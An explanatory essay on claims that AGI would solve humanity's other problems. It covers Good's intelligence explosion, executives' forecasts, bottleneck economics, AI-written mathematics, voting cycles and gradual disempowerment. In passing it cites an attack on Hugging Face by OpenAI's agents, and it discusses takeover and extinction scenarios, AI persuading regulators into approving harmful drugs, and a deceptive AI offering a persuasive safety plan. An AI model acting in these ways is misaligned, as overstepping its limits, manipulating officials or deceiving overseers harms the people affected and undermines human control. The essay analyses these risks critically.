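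She still sees a use for vague words. "AGI-pilled", slang for expecting AI to become extremely powerful soon, works well because it doesn't commit anyone to details. For systems far beyond today's, she suggests "superintelligence", which is as vague as "AGI" but still distant enough to indicate a direction. It may stop serving that purpose now that the US government calls AI of any kind "Super Intelligence".

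## Why do some people expect AGI to solve everything else?

The hope that a thinking machine will solve humanity's other problems is older than the term AGI. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing breaking German codes in the Second World War, described it in an IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). He expected an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better one. People would then hand over "all the problems of science and technology" to machines and no longer need to work. He didn't know whether the result would be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, so he thought it important to give the machines the aim of serving people.

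### The last invention

A later paper, Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), made the argument famous. It opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* explains that Good thought the nuclear arms race, pollution and war were too complex for people to handle without better thinking than their own.

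Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

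Barrat points out that people often leave out this condition. MIRI, a research institute best known for warning about AI, also ends the quotation just before it in its *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*. Without the condition, the sentence sounds like a promise. Good included it, but he was still relying on the machine to explain how to control it, much as some researchers now hope to leave alignment to AI.

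I. J. Good's definition doesn't guarantee the intelligence explosion he thought would "unquestionably" follow. A machine that surpasses any single person might still be worse at designing machines than the large team that built it, unless copies of it worked well together.

An explosion also depends on how quickly the work gets harder. Suppose the first machine needs two years to design its successor, and each new machine does this research twice as fast as the last:

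| Work needed for each new design | Years for successive designs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 … | Any number of designs within four years |
| Doubles each time | 2, 2, 2, 2 … | Steady progress |
| Triples each time | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 … | Progress slows down |

Machines improve machines in all three cases, but only the first is an explosion.

### What Hassabis, Altman and Schmidt have said

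Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, pitched the company to investors in 2010 with a two-step plan. McDowell (2026) quotes him recalling it: "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else." Hassabis said the investors were confused, "but we really meant it".

By "everything else" he seems to mean mainly science. In October 2026, just before repeating the plan, he described the goal as building AI, understanding the mind and then using AI "to understand science", according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. In July he wrote that AGI could help solve some of society's greatest challenges, giving drug discovery, clean energy and new materials as examples, according to Exame's *Abundância ou catástrofe?* (2026). He was confident that people could reduce the technical risks, but only if they gave themselves enough time,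 and he said they weren't doing that.

Hassabis is less hopeful about politics. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), he said that international agreement on AI "seems to be very difficult for the world to do" and cited climate change as a discouraging precedent. These remarks don't show what he expects once AGI exists, but they give no sign that he thinks it will make governments agree.

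Sam Altman of OpenAI has made broader promises, usually with qualifications. In his 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age", he predicted "astounding triumphs" such as "fixing the climate", though he said they would come "incrementally" (Fortune, 2024). PC Gamer also quotes the more modest sentence that followed, that with nearly limitless intelligence and abundant energy "we can do quite a lot". Altman also wrote, "Deep learning works, and we will solve the remaining problems". Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) presents this line as his answer to doubts about AI itself, which still made things up and cost a lot to run, so it may not be a promise to solve everything else, though it sounds like one.

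A year later, Altman (2025) wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "with abundant intelligence and energy (and good governance), we can theoretically have anything else". Good governance is a major condition, though he mentions it only in brackets. He added that developers must first solve alignment and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. In its policy proposals of April 2026, OpenAI likewise assumes that superintelligence will leave people with problems to solve. According to Fortune (2026), the company thinks the world will have to rethink everything from taxes to the length of the working day.

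At the Amazon conference in December 2026, Altman said that OpenAI's next models would "help us" build things and discover new science. Business Standard and TechRadar's *The rate of change has really been astonishing* (2026) quote him differently, but in both versions people still supply the ideas.

In 2024, an interviewer asked Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, whether the world could meet both AI's demand for energy and its own climate goals. In his much-quoted reply, reported in ITPro's *We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway*, Schmidt said the world would miss the goals anyway "because we're not organized to do it". He accepted that AI's energy needs would be a problem, but said he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem" than constrain AI and still have the problem.

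Schmidt was talking about AI in general, not AGI, and he called it a bet. By "the problem" he could have meant climate change or only AI's demand for electricity. Elsayed-Ali (2025) takes it to mean climate change and cites the remark, along with Altman's line about fixing the climate, as an example of wildly optimistic predictions. Marcus, in *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, objects that Schmidt has a large stake in AI companies, and asks whether AI is valuable enough to society to justify the bet.

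### The argument in full

None of these men states the whole argument, but their remarks support a version with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Most large problems persist because people lack the knowledge to solve them, or enough skilled workers to apply what they know.
2. AGI would supply both knowledge and skilled labour cheaply.
3. AGI would improve itself, so the supply would keep growing and getting better.
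4. Therefore, once AGI exists, the remaining problems will fall quickly.

The best evidence for the first two premises is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. According to Mint, it effectively solved that problem in 2020. DeepMind then used it to predict the structures of more than 200 million proteins, nearly all those known, and released the results for free. A lack of knowledge had been holding biologists back, and once the system existed, using it millions of times took few resources.

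Altman similarly expects the cost of intelligence in general to fall to nearly that of electricity once machines can build data centres. He puts the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, so at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar would pay for the electricity used by about 29,000 queries. An AI would need far more computing to do a good researcher's day of work than to answer a query, but that work could still become very cheap.

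However, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. If most problems persist for lack of knowledge or labour, the argument covers only those, and even they can have other causes. Suppose a town has no clean water because nobody has designed a suitable pump and because two landowners refuse to let a pipe cross their fields. A free engineer can design the pump, but the town still has no clean water. The argument needs the further premise that nothing else stands in the way. Even Dario Amodei, who expects AI to speed up science enormously, accepts that there are limits to what intelligence can do. Schmidt himself blamed the missed climate goals on a lack of organisation, not a lack of knowledge.

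### Sufficient, best investment, or worth waiting for?

People who say that AGI will solve everything may mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

The strong version is the endpoint claim, that AGI is sufficient to solve everything else. It requires all the premises, including the extra one. The system must also stay under control, and the people who have the problems must get access to it. OpenAI's *Introducing AI economy stories* (2025) comes close to this claim when it promises that today's biggest problems "will in fact be solvable". But solvable problems can remain unsolved, as measles shows, since children still die of it although a vaccine has long been able to prevent it.

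A more modest claim is that AGI is the best single investment. It could be true even if AGI solved only a few large problems, but it requires a comparison with other uses of the same money. Suppose a donor believes that safe AGI would be worth a thousand times as much as curing a certain disease. Her money would raise the chance of safe AGI by one in 100,000, or give a 5% chance of finding the cure. Counting the cure as 1, the expected values are:

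AGI: 1,000 × 0.00001 = 0.01

Cure: 1 × 0.05 = 0.05

The cure is the better investment by a factor of five, although its benefit would be a thousand times smaller. If her money could raise the chance of safe AGI by one in 10,000, AGI would be twice as good an investment as the cure. But a small donor probably can't add much to a field in which companies already invest billions. And if Hassabis is right that safety takes time, money that only speeds up the race to build AGI could make safe AGI less likely.

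The riskiest claim is that other problems can wait for AGI. That is true only if AGI arrives soon, solves the problem, and undoes the harm done in the meantime. Suppose a health programme would save 50,000 lives a year, and a government cancels it at the end of 2026 because it expects AGI to cure the disease. Shane Legg gives his "minimal AGI" a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. If the cure comes at the end of that year, 100,000 people will have died whom the programme would have saved. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median arrival year is 2050 if AGI arrives this century. If the cure comes at the end of 2050, the number is 1.2 million. The two forecasts use different definitions of AGI, so the government would have to know which kind can cure the disease before it could estimate how many people would die because of the delay.

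Schmidt's bet has a similar difficulty, because an AI system that later designs a better power station doesn't remove the carbon already emitted. ITPro cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that data centres would emit 2.5 billion tons of carbon through 2030, about three times as much as they would without generative AI. Schmidt could still be right if constraining AI would delay clean energy enough to cause even more emissions, but his remark as reported didn't include the estimate needed to show that.

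### Could anything prove the strong version wrong?

Suppose a company announces AGI in 2028, and cancer and war are both still common in 2040. Someone who believes AGI is sufficient to solve everything else can reply that the system wasn't really AGI, because real AGI would have solved both. Unless the definition is fixed, they can say this about any system, however capable it is. The claim that AGI would solve everything then becomes true by definition, so it can't help a government decide whether to keep funding cancer research.

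Denying that a system is AGI isn't always an evasion. Someone who rejected Huang's announcement in September because Astra couldn't do most jobs was applying a standard that OpenAI had published eight years earlier. The denial becomes an evasion when people wait to see which problems remain before they decide what counts as AGI.

In Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026), Hassabis's sign of AGI is "true creativity", including the ability to ask the right scientific questions. Deciding whether a system has it would take a lot of judgment. He has also proposed a firmer test, which Free Press Journal's *It's Soon* (2026) calls the Einstein Test. Developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein had by 1915. A single later document in the training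 data could spoil the test. The test also doesn't cover cancer or climate change, so a system could pass it without solving either.

Someone who expects AGI to solve everything else could make a falsifiable prediction by naming a test for AGI, a problem and a deadline. For example, they could say that deaths from cancer will halve within ten years of a system passing the Einstein Test.

People can already test the premises behind the claim that AGI would solve everything else on narrower systems, for instance by counting how many new medicines come from AlphaFold's free protein structures, though nobody can test the claim itself until AGI exists. Hassabis himself says that after years of promises from AI leaders, it is time to actually cure cancer.

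### The same threshold, with the opposite ending

Some pessimists expect superintelligence to end all other problems by ending humanity. Good moved from the optimistic view to this one. In 1998 he wrote a short autobiography for an award ceremony, and Barrat later obtained a copy. In it, Good recalled his old opening line about the "survival" of man and suspected that the word should now be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replied to Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, writing that "the default is for everything to be not fine".

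Several objections to the endpoint claim also apply to this view. Pessimists who expect a sudden takeover often rely on Good's intelligence explosion, which may not happen if each improvement is much harder than the last. If people survive a system that its makers call superintelligent, pessimists can also protect their claim from testing by saying the system wasn't superintelligent yet. And someone who gives up on climate policy because they expect AI to kill everyone soon is gambling on timing, just as someone who gives up on it because they expect AI to fix the climate soon is.

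Other objections to the optimists are much weaker against the pessimists. Quarrels between governments could keep AGI from solving the climate problem, but they also make AGI harder to control, as Good came to believe. The strong version of the optimists' claim also requires AGI to solve every problem, while the pessimists' requires only one disaster. If AGI has a 95% chance of solving each of 20 problems, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that it solves all of them is only 36% (0.95²⁰). If 20 systems each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 64%. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and systems built in similar ways would probably fail in similar ways, which would lower the 64% figure.

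Waiting for proof is also a worse option with the pessimists' claim, because if they are right, nobody would survive to record the result. Pessimists have to rely on evidence from smaller failures, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. That attack is a warning about control, but much weaker evidence that a more capable system would kill everyone.

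## Which problems would more intelligence speed up, and what would hold them back?

Even a superintelligent system that stayed under control would sometimes have to wait for a cell culture to grow or for patients to finish two years on a drug. How much AGI could solve, and how soon, depends on how often thinking is the slow part of the work.

### Returns to intelligence

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He rejects both the idea that this country would transform the world within days and the idea that it could contribute little because everything else is slow.

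To get an answer between the two, he borrows the economists' idea of marginal returns, the extra output from one more unit of an input when the other inputs stay the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei suggests asking the same about intelligence: how much would being smarter help with this task, and how soon? He lists five things that can run short when intelligence is plentiful:

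| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments depend on the result of the one before |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead, such as three bodies pulling on one another by gravity |
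| Constraints from humans | Laws, habits and fears have limited the use of nuclear power and supersonic flight |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light, and computing takes a minimum of energy |

Of these limits, only the physical laws are absolute. Amodei expects that intelligence will make it possible to get around many of the others over time, for instance through a new laboratory method that makes some animal experiments unnecessary.

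For biology, Amodei predicts 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or changing living things. His best example is the gene-editing method CRISPR. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. No single experiment lasted 25 years, so more researchers, or cleverer ones, might have realised this sooner. The example isn't clear-cut, because biologists first had to find out by experiment what the system did for bacteria. Amodei allows for this kind of delay, which is why he doubts that 100 years of progress could happen in one year.

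### The arithmetic of a slow step

Suppose a new drug takes ten years, of which discovery takes three and trials and approval take seven. If AI makes discovery instantaneous, the drug still takes seven years:

10 ÷ 7 ≈ 1.43

The whole process is only 1.43 times as fast. Computer engineers know the general rule as Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/k)

Here p is the share of the total time spent on the improved step, and k is how many times faster that step becomes. With p = 0.3, making discovery ten times faster makes the whole process 1.37 times as fast. Making discovery instantaneous would save less than four more months. Getting the drug in one year requires shortening the trials.

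The rule describes how long one drug takes, but patients also benefit from having more drugs. If cheap discovery let companies start ten times as many trials, the first new drug would still take seven years, but ten times as many could then arrive every year. Running those trials would require far more patients, doctors and hospital places. Better research could also help companies choose which drugs to test. If five in ten succeeded in trials instead of one in ten, the same number of trials would produce five times as many approved drugs.

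Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. Statisticians use a rule of thumb for the number of patients they need:

patients per group ≈ 16 ÷ d²

Here d is the drug's effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much patients usually vary. Detecting an effect of 0.2 takes about 400 patients per group, while detecting an effect of 0.8 takes only 25. Amodei points out that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and thinks about a year per drug would be fast enough for his forecast.

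But a very effective drug can still be dangerous. A trial needs about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, however well the drug works. Some harms also appear only after a long time. Amodei acknowledges a similar problem with drugs against ageing, whose trials would need a faster measure of success than whether patients live longer.

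### Weak links in an economy

Economists have applied the same reasoning to whole economies. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, suggest that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". A simple version has two equally important tasks, say designing houses and building them, and combines them with a harmonic mean:

output = 2 ÷ (1/a + 1/b)

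If a and b are both 1, output is 1. If AI makes design ten times as productive, output rises to 1.82. If design becomes unlimited, output rises only to 2, because the builders are no faster than before. An ordinary average would keep rising, which would wrongly imply that more designs could make up for unbuilt houses.

How low the ceiling is depends on how easily people can use more of one thing to make up for less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is 0.5 for the harmonic mean, and close to zero when tasks combine like the ingredients of a fixed recipe. When it is 1 or more, there is no ceiling. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, give a general formula for values below 1. If the tasks that account for a share s of spending become unlimited, output is multiplied by

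(1 − s)^(σ/(σ − 1))

The formula gives these maximum gains:

| Share of spending on the unlimited tasks | Gain if σ = 0.5 | Gain if σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 100% | 19% |
| 90% | 900% | 78% |
| 99% | 9,900% | 216% |

Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, so the top row roughly shows what would happen if all software became free. The economist Charles Jones, one of the two Joneses above, makes this comparison in work summarised by Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). Jones also calculates that replacing all cognitive labour, about half of the economy's inputs, would raise GDP by 19%, which matches the second row with σ = 0.2. With the harmonic mean, the gain would be five times as large, so the result depends heavily on σ, which economists can only estimate.

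The historical record partly supports Jones. A desktop computer today is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year, as it has since 1870. Electricity, antibiotics and the internet didn't change the long-run rate either. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* adds that economies have already taken on many more researchers. Given the steady growth rate, this weakens the case that large numbers of artificial ones would automatically raise it.

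But all these technologies left people with essential work to do, and the ceiling exists only while some essential task remains slow. Aghion and colleagues show that if machines take over every task, including research, growth can keep accelerating. In some versions of their model, income becomes infinite within a finite time, which means the model no longer describes a possible economy.

Forecasts therefore depend on the last tasks to be automated. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, simulate two cases. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, American growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060. They call the numbers preliminary, and they used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks businesses had automated in each year, so neither date deserves much weight, but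 the gap between the two outcomes is more informative.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI executives to how seriously they take such bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) replies to Jones that the elasticity stops mattering once AI has automated the weak links. This is mathematically correct, but no growth model can show whether or when AI will be able to do every essential task.

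Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that weak links may delay the benefits of AI and bring the risks forward. Every step in developing a new medicine has to work, but an attacker using an AI that is superhuman at software can do great damage by breaking a single link, such as the security of a virology laboratory.

### Mathematics: three hours to write, much longer to read

If Amodei is right about the limits he describes, mathematics should be among the first fields to speed up, because mathematicians don't have to wait for cells to grow and computers can check formal proofs.

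In October 2025, an OpenAI manager mistakenly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found published solutions that the list's keeper didn't know about. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results, from a model it hadn't released. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known open problem in theoretical computer science.

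OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. It isn't clear who found the error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* repeats OpenAI's statement that its own audit found it, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

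According to Infobae, about 42% of the main results had a formal proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, by late November. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable. But he worries about the majority that lack a Lean proof, and thinks some of them will contain errors, possibly serious ones. The independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted hasn't endorsed the results.

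Checking has become the slow step. If an expert needed 40 hours to check each manuscript, all 722 would take 28,880 hours, or more than 14 years of full-time work. Formal proofs can greatly reduce this time, though people still have to check the formal statement. For the proposed Navier–Stokes solution, Mint gives 88 hours for finding the argument and only 17 for formalising and verifying it.

Mathematicians also want to understand the argument. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". Even if the proof is correct, he can't yet use its ideas in his own work.

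If most of the results hold up, they will be strong evidence that more intelligence speeds up a field where answers are easy to check and no experiments are needed. They will be much weaker evidence about cancer, because no program can check whether a cure works.

### Software: more code, few more releases

Software is like mathematics in some ways, since programmers can run a program to see whether it works. But the program also has to satisfy users, work with other programs and pass review by colleagues.

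Demirer and colleagues measured how AI tools affect different stages of this work. They combined public records from GitHub, where developers store and share code, with Microsoft's usage data to identify when more than 100,000 developers adopted a tool. They matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week one year earlier, then compared how their output changed over about 30 weeks. Choosing developers from an earlier year made it less likely that the comparison group was using the same tools.

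The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. With all three, average output changed as follows:

| Stage | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
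| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits therefore rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, close to the 0.2 on which Jones's figure of 19% is based.

The developers chose when to adopt the tools, so the study isn't an experiment, and some may have adopted them just before starting a big project. Demirer and colleagues tested for this by applying the same method to two coding tools without AI, and found very small effects. A harder problem is that the study counts releases but doesn't measure how good each one is. If developers put twice as many improvements into every release, the study would record no change.

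App stores provide a partial check on this. The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may not have had time to discover and try them. If time was the limit, better AI programmers wouldn't help much. The figures leave out software that companies write for their own use, where AI may be saving a lot of time.

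### Medicine: the discovery stage got shorter

AlphaFold removed one slow step from biology by making protein structures available without years of laboratory work. A drug developer with a structure still needs a molecule that affects the protein, evidence that the protein matters in the disease, and clinical trials.

One of the most advanced AI-designed drugs is Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, which treats a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico used AI to choose both the target protein and the molecule that acts on it, and had a candidate drug after about 18 months. People first took it in late 2021. The first trial of whether it helps patients had only 71 participants and produced results three years later, and a drug normally needs larger trials after that. So AI appears to have shortened the stage before human testing, while the testing itself took about as long as expected. A single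 drug can't show what is typical or whether AI-designed drugs succeed in trials more often, which may matter more than the months saved in the laboratory.

Amodei has one good reason for optimism about what happens after regulators approve a new medicine. Doctors generally use it, whereas many other inventions that work well technically never spread.

### The case for decades

Narayanan and Kapoor think that new technologies usually spread slowly and that AI will too. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, getting people to use them, and reorganising work around them. Different things limit the speed of each stage, and only the first depends mainly on AI research.

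Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, when factories had a separate motor for each machine, a new layout to suit the flow of work, and workers trained to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread even more slowly in medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous, because people will want evidence that it is safe. They conclude that the economic effects will take decades, even if AI methods improve quickly.

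### Which replies have evidence?

Optimists can answer that people are adopting AI faster than they adopted earlier technologies. The evidence for this is good in software. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written code and applied it to more than 30 million GitHub commits. They estimate that AI was writing 29% of Python functions in the United States, only a few years after the first widely used tools appeared.

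Narayanan and Kapoor warn against judging adoption by the number of users. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The Python estimate avoids that problem because it measures the share of the work. But programming is an unusually easy case, because a programmer, unlike a surgeon, can start using an AI tool without asking anyone, test the result in seconds and undo a mistake.

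Another reply is that AI could redesign the slow steps. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant asks how Amodei can be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid most of his bottlenecks. AlphaFold shows that computing can sometimes replace a slow laboratory method, but simulating a whole patient well enough to replace a trial is far harder, and success with proteins is little evidence that anyone can do it soon. Part of the delay with electricity was also a design problem. An AI might have quickly worked out the new factory layout, but the owners would still have had to pay for new buildings while the old ones were standing.

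Cheap artificial labour might also relieve many bottlenecks at once, which matters because improving one step at a time soon stops helping. In the ten-year drug example, suppose two of the seven years of trials go on paperwork, recruiting patients and analysing results. Removing those two years and the three years of discovery would make the process twice as fast, compared with 1.43 times as fast if only discovery were removed. Demirer and colleagues provide some evidence for this reply. Autocomplete, which helps only with writing code, raised releases by 10%. Adding agents, which also help with later stages, brought the total increase to 30%. The agents were also better models, so their wider range of tasks may not explain the whole difference.

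Robots would have to do the physical work that remains. In one example, Aghion and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could invent ways to make physical work much more productive, and growth then explodes there too. The results from mathematics and software don't test this assumption, because both kinds of work happen on a computer.

The least supported reply is that AI will persuade regulators to move faster. The COVID vaccines show that regulators can act within months, but they did so in an emergency, with very large trials and without a superintelligence. An AI that designed better trials could give regulators good reasons to approve a drug sooner, but one that was only better at arguing could also get a harmful drug approved sooner.

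## Which problems would remain even for a superintelligence?

Even if a superintelligence got past the slow steps in medicine, construction and energy, and a country gained a large new income, its citizens would still have to decide how to spend it. They want different things, and better engineering can't settle that disagreement.

### Conflicting aims

In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), Rittel and Webber called social problems of this kind "wicked" and contrasted them with the "tame" problems of science. By "wicked" they meant that nobody can describe the problem definitively. If a road is always jammed, a driver may say that it has too few lanes, a resident that there are too many cars, and an economist that driving is too cheap. Each description implies a different solution. Rittel and Webber concluded that a society with many values has no undisputed public good and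 no objective definition of fairness, so social policies can't simply be correct or false.

That claim is too strong for some policies. A road plan that leaves drivers, residents and taxpayers all worse off by their own standards is a mistake, and more intelligence would help people avoid it. The difficulty begins with plans that help some people at the expense of others, because someone has to decide how much each side counts. Rittel and Webber partly allow for such exceptions, since they accept talk of "optimal solutions" once people have imposed severe qualifications.

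A vote on how to use the new income may not produce a winner. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three options: a cash dividend (A), hospitals (B) and a fund for future generations (C).

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A | B | C |
| Group 2 | B | C | A |
| Group 3 | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer the dividend to hospitals, so A beats B by two to one. Groups 1 and 2 give B the same margin over C, and groups 2 and 3 give C the same margin over A. Whatever the country chooses, two thirds of its citizens would prefer another option, even though none of them is confused or badly informed.

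The order of voting then determines the result. If A faces B first and the winner faces C, C wins. If B faces C first, A wins, and if A faces C first, B wins. A superintelligence that controlled the order could choose the winner.

The obvious compromise is to spend a third of the money on each. Suppose every group gets one point for each unit of money that goes to its first choice, half a point for its second and nothing for its third. An equal split of one unit gives each group 0.5 points. But spending 60% on the dividend and 40% on the fund gives 0.6 points to group 1, 0.7 to group 3 and only 0.2 to group 2, so groups 1 and 3 would outvote group 2. The groups may still accept the equal split because they think it's fair, but then they are settling the matter by their sense of fairness.

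Enough wealth would make this vote unnecessary, because the country could pay for all three in full. That is a good reason to expect growth to end many quarrels over budgets. It wouldn't help when people want incompatible things, such as a reservoir and a wilderness in the same valley, or when they want to be richer than their neighbours.

AI can also help people find a compromise. Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, trained a language model called the Habermas Machine to mediate in small British groups that disagreed about issues such as Brexit, immigration and the minimum wage. Participants wrote their opinions, and the model drafted a group statement, then revised it in response to their criticisms. According to the abstract in *Science*, the 5,734 participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators,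 and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. The groups were also less divided afterwards, which didn't happen when people only shared their opinions.

This is good evidence that AI can find wording that people on different sides will endorse. There is little other evidence, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* notes how little empirical work has evaluated such tools. Endorsing a statement is also easier than agreeing on a budget. All three groups above might support "the new income should benefit people now and later" and still vote in a cycle, with each option losing to another. If the discussion led group 3 to rank the dividend first, A would beat both alternatives. So a mediator can help people reach a majority by changing their minds, but if their rankings stay the same, no amount of intelligence can find a majority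 winner.

*Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, accepts the trial's results but argues that AI should support the human relationships in a democratic discussion. Those relationships matter if people keep to a compromise partly because they have listened to one another.

### Losing influence without a takeover

The vote also assumes that the citizens have the power to decide. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose this power permanently without any AI system plotting against them.

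Kulveit and colleagues begin with why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but the systems also depend on people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour for over a century. A customer can reliably buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and she can pay for it because someone needs her work. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may protect people more than their deliberate choices do, but it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen an economy without it.

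If AI does a job better and more cheaply, firms that still employ people to do it lose business to competitors that use AI. Wages then stop being the main way money reaches households, and firms have less reason to produce what households want.

People could become richer during this process. Suppose spending in today's economy totals 100 units, and people account for 70 of them. If the total grows to 2,000 and people spend 140, their spending doubles but their share falls from 70% to 7%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute when people can no longer afford what they need. If firms run by AI bid up the price of land and energy fivefold, people with twice as much money can buy only 40% as much of them as before.

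States would also need their citizens less. A government funded by taxes on work has a reason to educate its workers and listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes from AI companies to today's "rentier states", which live on oil and tend to be less responsive to their people. Governments also rely on soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders that automated forces might not. Cultural ideas that ruined the communities that held them have tended to die out with those communities, but ideas that machines write and pass on to other machines wouldn't face that limit.

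One system may not be able to correct another. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for instance, citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. This would solve the economic problem but make the political one worse. The companies could also spend part of their growing wealth lobbying against the tax.

Solving alignment for each AI system wouldn't prevent any of this. One company's AI might cut staff as its owner asked, another might run a successful advertising campaign, and a third might advise a minister well, yet people as a whole could still lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They suggest at least measuring it, for example by tracking AI's share of GDP and of major corporate decisions.

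*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and a similar scenario, points out that such accounts assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. But AI companies need customers, stable courts and a reliable electricity supply, and a society losing all three might not be able to keep building better AI.

It is also uncertain whether people who lost their economic value would lose their political power. Retired people do little paid work, yet democratic governments compete for their votes, and Norway remained a democracy after it found oil. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in countries that still need their children as workers, soldiers and officials, and that Norway's democracy was already well established. The comparison with oil states makes it plausible that people would lose bargaining power, but it is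 much weaker evidence that the loss would be permanent or could lead to extinction, as the paper also argues.

### Could AI solve alignment for us?

Kulveit and colleagues set aside the problem of making an AI system do what its owner wants. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably for a superintelligence. Some researchers hope, much as I. J. Good did, that AI will find a way.

The hope that a superintelligence will help make AI safe is circular if people don't yet trust that superintelligence. An honest system and a deceptive one could both deliver an impressive safety plan and recommend following it, so the plan alone wouldn't show which kind of system produced it.

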